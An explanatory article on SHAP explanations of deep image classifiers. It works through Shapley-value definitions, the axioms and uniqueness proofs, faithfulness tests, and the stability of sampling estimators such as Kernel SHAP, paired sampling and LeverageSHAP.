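# SHAP explanations of deep image classifiers: what Shapley values show and how stable their estimates are

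## What a SHAP explanation of an image prediction is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns each part of the input a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the model's output minus a starting value. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or regions of the picture. Software usually displays the numbers as an attribution map, an image in which red marks the parts that raised a class's score and blue marks the parts that lowered it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method is based on the Shapley value, an older idea from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

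A deep image classifier is a neural network with many layers that takes an image's pixel values and outputs one number per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax, the last step, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. An explanation can divide up either the logit or the probability of a class, and "class score" here means either one.

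A deep image classifier has millions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why it labeled a particular photograph "dog". In its basic form, SHAP covers parts of the photograph, runs the altered image through the network, and records the score for "dog", all without examining the weights.

### Turning a photograph into a game

In mathematics, a cooperative game is a rule that assigns a number to every possible group, or coalition, of players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company. The players are employees, a coalition's number is the profit on a day when only those employees come to work, and the question is how much to pay each employee. They also point out that a machine-learning model is not a game by default. It needs a complete input and has no built-in output for half a photograph, so someone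 has to construct the game.

For an image the construction goes like this. Divide the picture into players, which may be single pixels, square patches or superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds). Pick one class and keep it fixed. Choose a replacement rule, meaning what goes in the place of a hidden player: grey, a blur, pixels from other images. Then, for any coalition $S$, build the masked image $x_S$, in which the members of $S$ keep their own pixels and the replacement covers everything else. Run the network on it and take the score. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, write the result as

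$$v(S) = [f(x_S)]_y$$

where $f$ gives the vector of logits and $y$ is the chosen class. This rule $v$ is the value function. The class $y$ stays the same for every coalition, even for masked images that the network would label as something else entirely.

The replacement rule is part of the definition of $v$, and a later section discusses how much the explanation depends on it. A common alternative to a single fixed replacement is to average the model's output over the possible contents of the hidden parts. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ this way, as the expected output given only the visible features.

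In a small example game, the players are three parts of a photograph of a dog on a lawn: the head H, the body B and the grass G. The class is "dog", and the invented dog logits for each coalition are as follows.

| Visible players | Dog logit |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| H | 4 |
| B | 2 |
| G | 1 |
| H, B | 5 |
| H, G | 5 |
| B, G | 4 |
| H, B, G | 6 |

One way to measure how much the head contributes to the final logit of 6 is to hide it in the full photograph. The logit drops to 4, so the head gets 2. The same test gives the body 1 and the grass 1, for a total of 4, which leaves a third of the logit unassigned. Another way is to start from the fully covered image and reveal one player alone. This gives the head 4, the body 2 and the grass 1, for a total of 7. The two tests disagree because a player's contribution depends on which other players are visible. The body adds 2 when nothing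 else is visible, 1 when only the head is, and 3 when only the grass is.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley's solution is to let the players enter one at a time, in every possible order, and to give each player its average effect on entering. The change in $v$ when a player joins a given coalition is its marginal contribution. Three players can enter in six orders:

| Order of entry | H adds | B adds | G adds |
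| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H, B, G | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| H, G, B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B, H, G | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B, G, H | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G, H, B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| G, B, H | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **19/6** | **10/6** | **7/6** |

So the head gets about 3.17, the body 1.67 and the grass 1.17. These values sum to 6 because every row of the table goes from the covered image to the full one. Every row therefore sums to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, and so does the average of the rows.

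Nobody needs to list orders to write this down in general. For a set $N$ of $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all coalitions that leave out $i$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to one of them. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair, so the head's value is

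$$\tfrac{1}{3}(4-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5-2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(6-4) = \tfrac{19}{6}.$$

The Shapley value of player $i$ is also the average amount that $i$ adds to a coalition drawn at random in two steps. The first step picks a size from 0 to $n-1$, each equally likely, and the second picks a random coalition of that size from the other players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it in nearly the same way, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

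The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, so the head's credit depends as much on nearly blank versions of the photograph as on nearly complete ones.

### Where the idea came from

Lloyd Shapley derived the formula in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, from three axioms that he thought a reasonable valuation should satisfy. He wanted to determine what taking part in a game is worth to a player. The next section examines the argument based on such axioms.

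Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) extended the Shapley value to single predictions of a classifier in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. The general methods of the time hid one feature and measured how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 when either value is hidden, so each value, tested alone, appears to contribute nothing. The Shapley value considers all subsets, including the one where both values are hidden. Hiding both leaves a 3/4 chance that the answer is 1, and the Shapley value splits the remaining 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each value. Similarly, in a photograph of two dogs, covering either dog alone may hardly change the dog score.

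They also proposed sampling the orders rather than going through them all. In 2014 they introduced a variant that fills in hidden features with values from the training data, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley sampling values. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee mostly unified existing work. They showed that six existing explanation methods all produce a sum of per-feature credits, argued that Shapley values are the only such credits with certain desirable properties, and offered new ways to estimate them. The name SHAP and the software package helped the approach spread.

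### Reading the red and the blue

Software colours each player's region on the map according to its credit, red for positive and blue for negative, with deeper colours for larger magnitudes. In the dog photograph, all three regions are red, and the head is the darkest. The grass would be pale, but if it fills most of the photograph, it will also fill most of the map. This can make the grass look more important than it is, because the eye adds up coloured area even though each colour shows the credit for a whole region.

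Each map explains the score for one class, so a classifier with ten classes yields ten maps for the same image, and a region can be red in one and blue in another. Nagarajan and colleagues added a red marker to every dog image and some of the cat images in a dataset, but to none of the bird images, so the marker became a cue for "dog". In a cat photograph with the marker, the same pixels can raise the dog score and lower the cat score. A blue region therefore lowers the network's score for the chosen class, while a region with no influence gets a value of zero and no colour.

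A SHAP explanation can also assign credit to blank areas. The lecture slides *Shapley values* (Covert and Lee, 2022) show maps for a handwritten digit in which the lack of a line across the top counts against "nine". The blank area is informative because ink there would have changed the score.

A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it can be positive even when the player lowers the class score of the complete image. If only the full photograph's score in the dog game changed, from 6 to 4.5, adding the grass to a visible head and body would lower the logit from 5 to 4.5. The grass's six marginal contributions would be −0.5, 1, −0.5, 2, 1 and 1, which average 4/6, so the grass would still appear red on the map. Nagarajan and colleagues call a player that lowers the complete image's class score in this way a contextual distractor.

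Credits also measure change from a base value, the score of the fully covered image, which need not be zero or neutral. *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer*, an example in SHAP's documentation, prints the base values for one picture as probabilities across a thousand classes. Nearly all are tiny, but one is about 0.20 and, judging by the order of the printed class names, belongs to "nematode". The map for that class would divide the difference between 0.20 and the final probability, so it would have to be mostly blue for a picture of anything else.

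### Why exact values are out of reach

Each player is either visible or hidden, so $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, and the formula uses the score of every coalition. With three players, the network must run eight times. A photograph cut into a four-by-four grid of patches requires $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs. A machine that processes a thousand images a second would finish these in about a minute. With 50 superpixels, the count is about $10^{15}$, and the same machine would need more than 35,000 years. If the players are the individual pixels of a 224-by-224 image, a common input size, the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits. A replacement rule that averages over 100 background images multiplies the number of runs by 100. Covert and Lee put the practical limit at around 20 players.

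Every map with a realistic number of regions is therefore estimated from a small fraction of the coalitions. An explanation's budget is the number of network evaluations used to compute it. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for a handwritten digit. SHAP's ResNet50 example recommends 300 to 500 evaluations for a colour photograph, but its code uses 100. The estimation error is the difference between a computed SHAP value and the exact Shapley value of the same game.

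### Three things that can change a map

Two people can get different maps for the same photograph because of differences in the network, the definition of the game or the estimation error. Of these, the user wants to learn only about the network. Chen and colleagues organise 24 algorithms by how they remove features, which determines the game, and by how they estimate the Shapley values.

The dog example shows how much the definition of the game alone can change the result. Suppose we divide the probability instead of the logit, and assume for simplicity that the network has just one other class, whose logit is always 0. The dog probability is then $1/(1+e^{-v})$, and the exact Shapley values are about 0.228 for the head, 0.172 for the body and 0.097 for the grass. The head's share of the total drops from 53 to 46 percent and the body's rises from 28 to 35, because the head alone already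 brings the probability to 0.98 and anything added after it can contribute almost nothing. Both sets of values are correct, but one divides the logit and the other divides the probability. Changing the players or the replacement pixels can have the same kind of effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley explanation.

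Averaging the logit game over only two of the six orders introduces estimation error. If the two orders drawn at random are B, G, H and G, B, H, the head gets 2, the body 2.5 and the grass 1.5, so the body ranks above the head. If they are H, B, G and G, H, B, the head gets 4 and the others get 1 each. Both estimates sum to 6, so checking the sum does not reveal the error. Averaging over more orders would bring both estimates towards the exact values of 19/6, 10/6 and 7/6, but it would not remove the difference between the logit game and the probability game.

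The map also depends on the network. If we retrain the network on photos of dogs indoors and on beaches, the grass may lose its credit, and the map should show that change.

One cannot tell which of these happened from two finished maps alone. To find out, one has to hold two of them fixed and vary the third. For example, if one runs the same explanation of the same network again with a new random seed, any difference is estimation error.

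### Faithfulness, insertion and deletion

An attribution map could give the exact Shapley values of a well-defined game and still misrepresent how the network made its prediction. A map's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what the network used. Faithfulness is hard to measure because, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) repeats from Hooker and colleagues, explanations have no ground truth. Asking people whether a map looks right does not help much. Suppose the network relied on the lawn, a shortcut feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the dog. A faithful map would highlight the lawn, and most people would mark it wrong.

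Petsiuk, Das and Saenko made this argument in *RISE* (2018) and proposed two automatic scores to replace human judgement. Both use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. For the deletion score, pixels are removed from the image step by step, the most important first, and the score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction removed. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so lower is better. For the insertion score, pixels are added in the same order to an image that starts without them. A good map makes the probability rise early, so higher is better. Researchers average each score over many test images.

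With the dog logits in place of probabilities, the exact map ranks head, body, grass. Insertion gives logits of 0, 4, 5 and 6, and the area under the straight lines joining them is 4. Deletion gives 6, 4, 1 and 0, with an area of about 2.67. A map with the reverse ranking would get 2.67 on insertion and 4 on deletion, which is worse on both. A map that swapped only the body and the grass would match the exact map's 4 on insertion, because the head with either one gives a logit of 5, but it would get 3 on deletion instead of 2.67. Both scores depend only on the ranking, so a map that gave 5.8 to the head, 0.15 to the body and 0.05 to the grass would get the same scores as the true Shapley values.

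Like the game, both scores need a rule for replacing pixels. According to *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the RISE version of insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image, while deletion ends in black. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from pure black, and prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion begins with images far from it. It also found that insertion tends to give better scores to maps that spread their credit widely, so a method can rank high on one score and low on the other.

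## The case for Shapley values as the rule for sharing credit

Defenders of Shapley values argue from axioms. They list properties that any sensible rule for sharing credit should have, then prove that only the Shapley value has all of them. They argue this way because explanations have no ground truth against which to check a rule's maps. Recent papers still make this argument. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes the four usual axioms as "natural requirements on an attribution rule". *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) concludes that the axioms make the Shapley value well suited to explaining machine-learning models, at least "from a theoretical perspective".

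### The four axioms in a picture

Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully covered one, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This rules out maps whose credits total less or more than that difference. In the dog game, covering one region at a time fails this requirement because the credits add up to only 4 of the 6 logit points.

Symmetry requires that two players get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. If a dog's left and right eyes are interchangeable in this sense, a map cannot give the left eye more credit just because the software processes the image from left to right.

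The null player axiom gives zero credit to a player that never changes the score, whatever else is visible. This rules out maps that highlight a sharp edge or a bright patch of sky just because it is vivid, when it has no effect on the network's score.

Linearity concerns how credit combines when games are added. If a classifier averages the logits of two networks, its map must be the average of their maps. A region that gets no credit from either network therefore gets no credit in the averaged map.

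Shapley proved in 1953 that the average over orders of entry is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms in every game. The proof, as Sarpong and Commey sketch it, breaks a game into simple ones. In each simple game, a particular team of players earns 1 point if all its members are visible and nothing otherwise. The null player axiom requires that players outside the team get nothing, and symmetry and efficiency together require that the members split the point equally. Every game is a weighted sum of these team games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the credits for the whole game.

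In the dog game, the head alone has weight 4, the body 2 and the grass 1. The head and body together have weight −1, because they give a logit of 5 when visible together rather than 4 + 2 = 6. Head and grass have weight 0, body and grass 1, and all three together −1. The head's credit is its own 4, plus half of the −1 for head and body and a third of the −1 for all three, which comes to 19/6, the same as the average over six orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko started by splitting the effect of each combination equally among its members, reasoning that the effect would not exist if any one of them were missing, and then proved that the result was the Shapley value.

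Other rules become possible if an axiom is dropped. For example, a rule that always adds the regions in the order head, body, grass gives them credits of 4, 1 and 1, and violates only symmetry. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, whereas the Shapley value puts equal weight on every coalition size. The Banzhaf value gives the head 3.25, the body 1.75 and the grass 1.25. These credits sum to 6.25, which is 0.25 more than the total to be shared. *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to such rules by Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), lists the Banzhaf value as satisfying symmetry and the null player axiom but not efficiency.

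### Lundberg and Lee's three properties

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee restated the argument for Shapley values in terms of three properties of explanations. One of these, local accuracy, is the same as efficiency and requires the base value plus all the credits to equal the model's output.

Missingness gives zero credit to a feature that is absent from the original input. A photograph normally has all its regions, so in this form the property constrains almost nothing. Sarpong and Commey's version gives zero credit to a feature that equals its replacement, which does constrain how credit is shared in images. If the replacement colour is black, a patch of pure black fur gets no credit.

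Consistency compares two models. Suppose an engineer retrains the dog classifier, and revealing the ear now adds at least as much to the score as before, whatever else is visible. Consistency requires that the ear's credit not go down. Without this property, the ear could lose credit when the network had come to rely on it more. Nobody can check that the condition on the ear's contributions holds for two real networks, though, because with 50 superpixels it covers $2^{49}$ coalitions for the ear alone.

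By their theorem, only the Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem relies on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, who replaced linearity and the null player axiom with a condition like consistency. Young also needed symmetry. Lundberg and Lee (2016) still included symmetry among the required properties in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but in 2017 they called it redundant.

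That was a mistake, as van Batenburg (2025) shows in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The counterexample is again the rule that adds players in a fixed order. The credits always add up to the total, and each player's credit is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall when all of that player's contributions rise. Yet if two interchangeable players score 1 each alone and 3 together, the first to enter gets 1 and the second gets 2. The thesis proves a corrected theorem with symmetry restored. This correction does little to weaken the case for Shapley values, since hardly anyone would want to give up symmetry.

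A more important limit is that the theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", the rule that turns a list of visible and hidden players into an image the network can process. An analyst has to choose the players, the replacement pixels and the score before applying the theorem. If one analyst covers hidden regions with grey and another blurs them, they define two different games, each with its own unique Shapley values, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between grey and blur.

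### What averaging adds to occlusion

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used on image networks in 2014, covers one region of the full image at a time and credits that region with the drop in score. It needs only 51 runs of the network for 50 regions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks explanation methods down into three choices: how to remove features, which model output to explain, and how to summarise each feature's effect. An analyst can run occlusion and SHAP with the same grey patches and the same logit, so that they differ only in the summary, which is the choice the Shapley axioms address.

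Suppose a face detector gives a score of 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 if neither is. Covering either eye alone leaves the score at 1 because the other is still visible, so occlusion credits neither eye, even though the score depends only on the eyes. If the eyes are added in random order, each has an even chance of coming first and raising the score from 0 to 1, so each eye's Shapley value is one half. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example has the same structure. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same point about removing one item at a time.

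Occlusion makes the opposite error if the detector needs both eyes. Covering either eye then lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each eye is credited with 1 point and the credits add up to 2, twice the actual score.

| Credit to left eye, right eye | Either eye is enough | Both eyes are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering one eye of the full face | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Revealing one eye alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
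| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Only the Shapley credits add up to 1 in both columns. They are also the same in both columns, so a SHAP map cannot show whether this detector needs both eyes or just one. Occlusion can show this, so it suits a user who wants to know what happens when something blocks one eye, but not one who wants to divide up the whole score.

### LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

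Lundberg and Lee also argued that their theorem applies to methods that seem to have little to do with game theory or coalitions. LIME hides random sets of superpixels, records the network's scores and fits a linear formula to them, giving more weight to masked images that are close to the original. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference image and passes the difference back through the layers to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output and is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron set to zero.

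All three produce a formula of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The theorem covers every explanation of this form. Any of these methods whose credits differ from the Shapley values must therefore break local accuracy, consistency or, after van Batenburg's correction, symmetry. The shared form is a loose bond in itself, since any list with one number per region fits it. The claim gets its force from the properties.

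LIME's formula can fail to match the real scores. We can fit it to the detector that needs only one eye, using made-up weights of 4 for the complete face, 2 for each face with one eye and 1 for the face with none. The best fit has a base of 4/9 and gives each eye 1/3. It predicts 10/9 for the complete face instead of 1, and 4/9 for the face without eyes instead of 0. If the weights fall off more steeply away from the complete face, both credits shrink towards zero, which is the credit occlusion gives each eye.

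Such a fit gives Shapley values only if the complete and fully covered images have infinite weight, so that the formula matches both exactly. Among the remaining images, nearly blank ones must have the same weight as nearly complete ones. LIME instead uses rule-of-thumb weights that favour images near the original, so its fit generally does not give Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that do, and the sampling method Kernel SHAP is based on them.

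### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee backed the theory with a few small experiments. One compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and the older method of sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its input features and the other only 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the older method for the same accuracy, and LIME's values could differ significantly from the Shapley values. In a similar experiment in their 2016 paper, LIME's weights reversed the direction of some effects in the 10-feature tree.

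They also ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with the explanations given by people who understand the model. In one study, 30 people saw a sickness score that was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and had to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives each symptom 1, whereas occlusion would give each −3.

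In the other study, 52 people read about three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right. The group earned one dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer, for a total of 5 dollars. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Lundberg and Lee took the most common human answer in each study and found that it agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods.

These results support the Shapley value as a model of how people share credit in tiny problems whose rules they know completely. They are weak evidence about explanations, because the task already asked people to divide a total, as the efficiency axiom requires, and neither problem involved an image or a neural network. Nobody could repeat the study with a large image classifier, because no participant could learn its full rule first.

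The only image experiment used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional and two dense layers. Lundberg and Lee used each method to choose 20 percent of the pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, then measured how much the log odds between the two classes changed. SHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples. Over 20 random images, the methods that came closer to Shapley values did better, including a version of DeepLIFT that its developers had revised to approximate them more closely.

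Results from twenty images and one pair of digits are weak evidence about photographs. Erasing certain strokes of an 8 leaves a believable 3, but a photograph missing a fifth of its pixels looks like nothing in the training data. Photographs would also need far more samples. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so using the same number of samples per pixel for a 224-by-224 photograph would take about 3.2 million samples. The comparison was also uneven, because SHAP and LIME explained the model's output, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised form of the layer before it.

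### From dividing money to explaining predictions

Shapley wrote his axioms for games with payoffs, and they may not suit explanations. Business partners have to divide exactly the money they earned, but the numbers on a heat map don't have to add up to any particular total.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko answered by interpreting the axioms as properties of explanations. Efficiency puts credits on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare across images and models. Symmetry gives features with identical influence identical credit, and the null player axiom gives irrelevant features zero credit. They argued that these properties together ensure that the credits reflect any effect the features have on the output.

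Linearity is harder to defend this way, because users rarely add two games together. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, uses the other three axioms as guides and gives linearity "no operational role". Defenders of Shapley values can drop it, because Young's theorem derives the same values using consistency instead. Consistency is easier to justify for someone comparing two versions of a network.

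Some defenders accept the axioms' consequences even where they are restrictive. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) applies the axioms unchanged to models with several outputs and proves that each output must then have its own separate attribution. For an image classifier, this means one map per class. The paper presents this result as conditional on the axioms, so anyone who wants an explanation that ties the outputs together must relax one of the axioms the theorem identifies.

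Critics reply that Shapley values are hard to use even if the axioms are reasonable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) summarises a 2024 critique by Verdinelli and Wasserman, who object that a Shapley value does not measure anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance, and can give credit to irrelevant variables. They were writing about the importance of variables across a whole dataset. For a single image, a region's SHAP value does have a definite meaning. It is the average change in the score when that region is added, taken over random orderings of the regions, but few users would think to ask for that quantity.

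Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that every effect shows up in the credits is also too strong. Naudot and colleagues give a game with three players in which the score is 1 if only the first is visible or only the other two are, and 0 otherwise. Every Shapley value is zero because the gains and losses cancel, even though the score depends on the players. They also test a requirement that is not on Shapley's list: the sign of a player's credit should match the effect of removing it from the full image. Occlusion always meets this requirement, but the Shapley value is certain to meet it only if revealing another region always raises the score, which is not guaranteed for image classifiers. Someone who cares most about this requirement can reject efficiency and keep occlusion without contradicting the uniqueness theorem.

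## The case that better sampling cures unstable estimates

The uniqueness theorem applies to exact Shapley values, but the SHAP map of a photograph is an estimate that can change with the random seed. People who design estimators mostly treat this instability as estimation error. They argue that the game has one exact answer, and that statistics can show how far an estimate is likely to be from it and how to get closer with the same amount of computation. They support this with proofs about the estimators and tests on games small enough to solve exactly.

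### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value most directly. It draws a few random orders of entry, records what each region adds when it enters, and averages the results. If it draws only the order G, B, H in the dog game, the grass adds 1, the body 3 and the head 2. The body then ranks first, although the exact credits of 19/6, 10/6 and 7/6 put the head first. None of the other five orders puts the body ahead of the head, but a user who drew this one would have no way of knowing that.

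Over the six orders, the head adds 4, 4, 3, 2, 4 and 2. The variance, which is the mean squared distance of these numbers from their average of 19/6, is 0.806. Averaging $m$ independent orders divides the variance by $m$, so the typical error of the head's credit is $\sqrt{0.806/m}$, or about $0.9/\sqrt{m}$. Under this square-root law, quadrupling the number of orders halves the error, and gaining one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many orders. Reducing the error for the head to about 0.01 would take about 8,000 random orders.

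Under this law, the error depends on how much a region's marginal contributions vary and how many orders the sampler draws, not on the number of coalitions, which is about $10^{15}$ for a photograph with 50 superpixels. But each order for such a photograph requires 49 new masked images, so 500 evaluations cover only about ten orders. The typical error of a region's credit is then nearly a third of the standard deviation of its marginal contributions.

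### Kernel SHAP as a fitted formula

Permutation sampling uses each step from one image to the next for a single region's credit. Kernel SHAP uses every image for all the regions at once. It looks for the credits whose sums best match the scores of the masked images, which means minimising

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} k(|S|)\,\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad k(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

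while forcing the credits to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The weight $k$ is the Shapley kernel, and the constraint takes the place of its infinite weight on the empty and the full coalition.

To see why this fit gives Shapley values, take two regions $i$ and $j$. At the best fit, moving a tiny amount of credit from $j$ to $i$ does not change the total squared error. The move only matters for images that show one of the two regions and hide the other. Match each image that shows $i$ with the one that shows $j$ instead, and call the other visible regions $T$. Setting the effect of the move to zero gives

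$$(\phi_i-\phi_j)\sum_T k(|T|+1)=\sum_T k(|T|+1)\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

There are $\binom{n-2}{t}$ sets $T$ of size $t$, and $k(t+1)\binom{n-2}{t}$ equals $1/n$ for every $t$. So every size counts equally, and $\phi_i-\phi_j$ is the average change in the score when $i$ replaces $j$. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same average. The two methods' credits therefore have the same differences and the same total, so they are equal. In the dog game, replacing the body with the head raises the score by 4 − 2 = 2 when nothing else is visible and by 5 − 4 = 1 when the grass is visible. The average is 1.5, which equals 19/6 − 10/6.

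The full sum has a term for nearly every one of the $2^n$ coalitions. Kernel SHAP therefore draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and fits the formula to those alone. The estimates are noisy because an additive formula cannot fit a non-additive network exactly, so the best fit depends on which coalitions are drawn. In the dog game, sampling only the head alone and the body alone gives credits of 4 for the head, 2 for the body and 0 for the grass. Sampling only the body with the grass and the head with the grass gives 2, 1 and 3. Both sets of credits add up to 6, but the second makes the grass the most important part of the photograph.

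Chance also affects the weights, because the sampled fit weights each coalition by the number of times it was drawn. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*, which describes a software package for Shapley values, that two coalitions of the same size can easily get different weights as a result. They recommend replacing the count with $p/(1-(1-p)^L)$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing the coalition and $L$ is the number of draws. In experiments by Olsen and Jullum, this correction and the paired sampling described below together matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with only 5 to 50 percent of the coalitions.

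### An order and its reverse

Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling for Kernel SHAP in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2021). Whenever the sampler draws a coalition, it also runs the network on the complement, an image that shows exactly the regions the coalition hid. The equivalent in permutation sampling is to follow each random order with its reverse.

In the dog game, the variance of the head's estimate falls from 0.403 with two independent orders to 0.056 with an order and its reverse. Both methods take the same number of passes through the regions. The paired orders give the head 3, 3 or 3.5, depending on the order drawn, and the head now ranks first in every case. The variance falls from 0.278 to 0.056 for the body, but only from 0.069 to 0.056 for the grass.

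The team games that make up the dog game explain these numbers. The head and body together have a weight of −1, and any single order assigns all of it to whichever of the two enters second. The reverse order assigns it to the other, so averaging the two orders gives each region half, which is the Shapley split. Effects that involve only two regions therefore cause no error. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves this in general: if no three regions interact, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values of every region. The SHAP manual had already made this claim, but Mayer and Wüthrich found no proof of it. The remaining error in the dog game comes from the −1 that belongs to all three regions together. The pair of orders assigns half of it to the first region, half to the last and none to the middle one, which is why all three have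 the same variance.

Paired Kernel SHAP is also exact for games without three-way effects, once it has enough different coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich compared the two paired methods on an artificial game with ten players. Permutation sampling had the smaller error per pair, but a pair of orders takes about 20 evaluations, compared with 2 for a pair of coalitions. For the same number of evaluations, Kernel SHAP had the smaller error.

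Pairing can also increase the variance. Suppose a face detector gives a score of 1 when at least two of three features (left eye, right eye, mouth) are visible. Whichever feature enters second gets the full score of 1, and reversing the order leaves the same feature second, so the reverse order adds no information. The estimate for each feature has a variance of 0.222 with a pair, against 0.111 with two independent orders. Mayer and Wüthrich's proof that pairing never increases the variance of Kernel SHAP in large samples does not contradict this, because it compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, which need half as many model evaluations.

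### The half of the game that does not matter

Pairing was a rule of thumb for some years before Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gave a general explanation of it. To follow it, sort the Shapley formula by image instead of by marginal contribution. With $s$ for the size of $S$, it becomes

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{s\binom{n}{s}}-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}.$$

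Now take a coalition $S$ that contains $i$ and its complement $S^c$, which does not. The complement has $n-s$ members, so its score enters with the same factor as the score of $S$ and the opposite sign. Hence

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{s\binom{n}{s}}.$$

Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S)-v(S^c)]$, which changes sign when the visible and hidden regions are swapped, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S)+v(S^c)]$, which stays the same. The even part has no effect on any Shapley value. In the dog game, the head alone and the body with the grass both score 4, so this pair contributes nothing to the head's credit. If both scores rose to 14, every region's credit would stay the same.

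When an estimator draws unpaired images, the even part adds noise. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the even and odd parts, and that only the odd one affects the credits. This also explains the result for the face detector, whose scores for $S$ and $S^c$ always sum to 1. Its even part is therefore constant, and pairing uses half the budget to remove noise that isn't there. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that pairing is not guaranteed to help, since it halves the number of independent observations, but in their comparison with 10,000 samples, unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset.

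### LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP

LeverageSHAP keeps Kernel SHAP's regression but changes how coalitions are sampled. Leverage measures how strongly one data point can pull a fitted formula, and in this regression each coalition size has the same total leverage. LeverageSHAP therefore picks a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size, and reweights the images so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values. With 50 superpixels, about 11 percent of Kernel SHAP's draws show exactly one region and less than 1 percent show exactly 25, whereas each size makes up about 2 percent of LeverageSHAP's draws.

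The fitted formula is still additive. Fumagalli and colleagues describe PolySHAP, which adds terms for groups of regions. Each term counts only when its whole group is visible. PolySHAP fits this larger formula to the sampled images, then divides each group's coefficient equally among its regions. If the sample includes every coalition, the result is again the exact Shapley values. With a smaller sample, the extra terms can account for interactions that would otherwise appear as noise.

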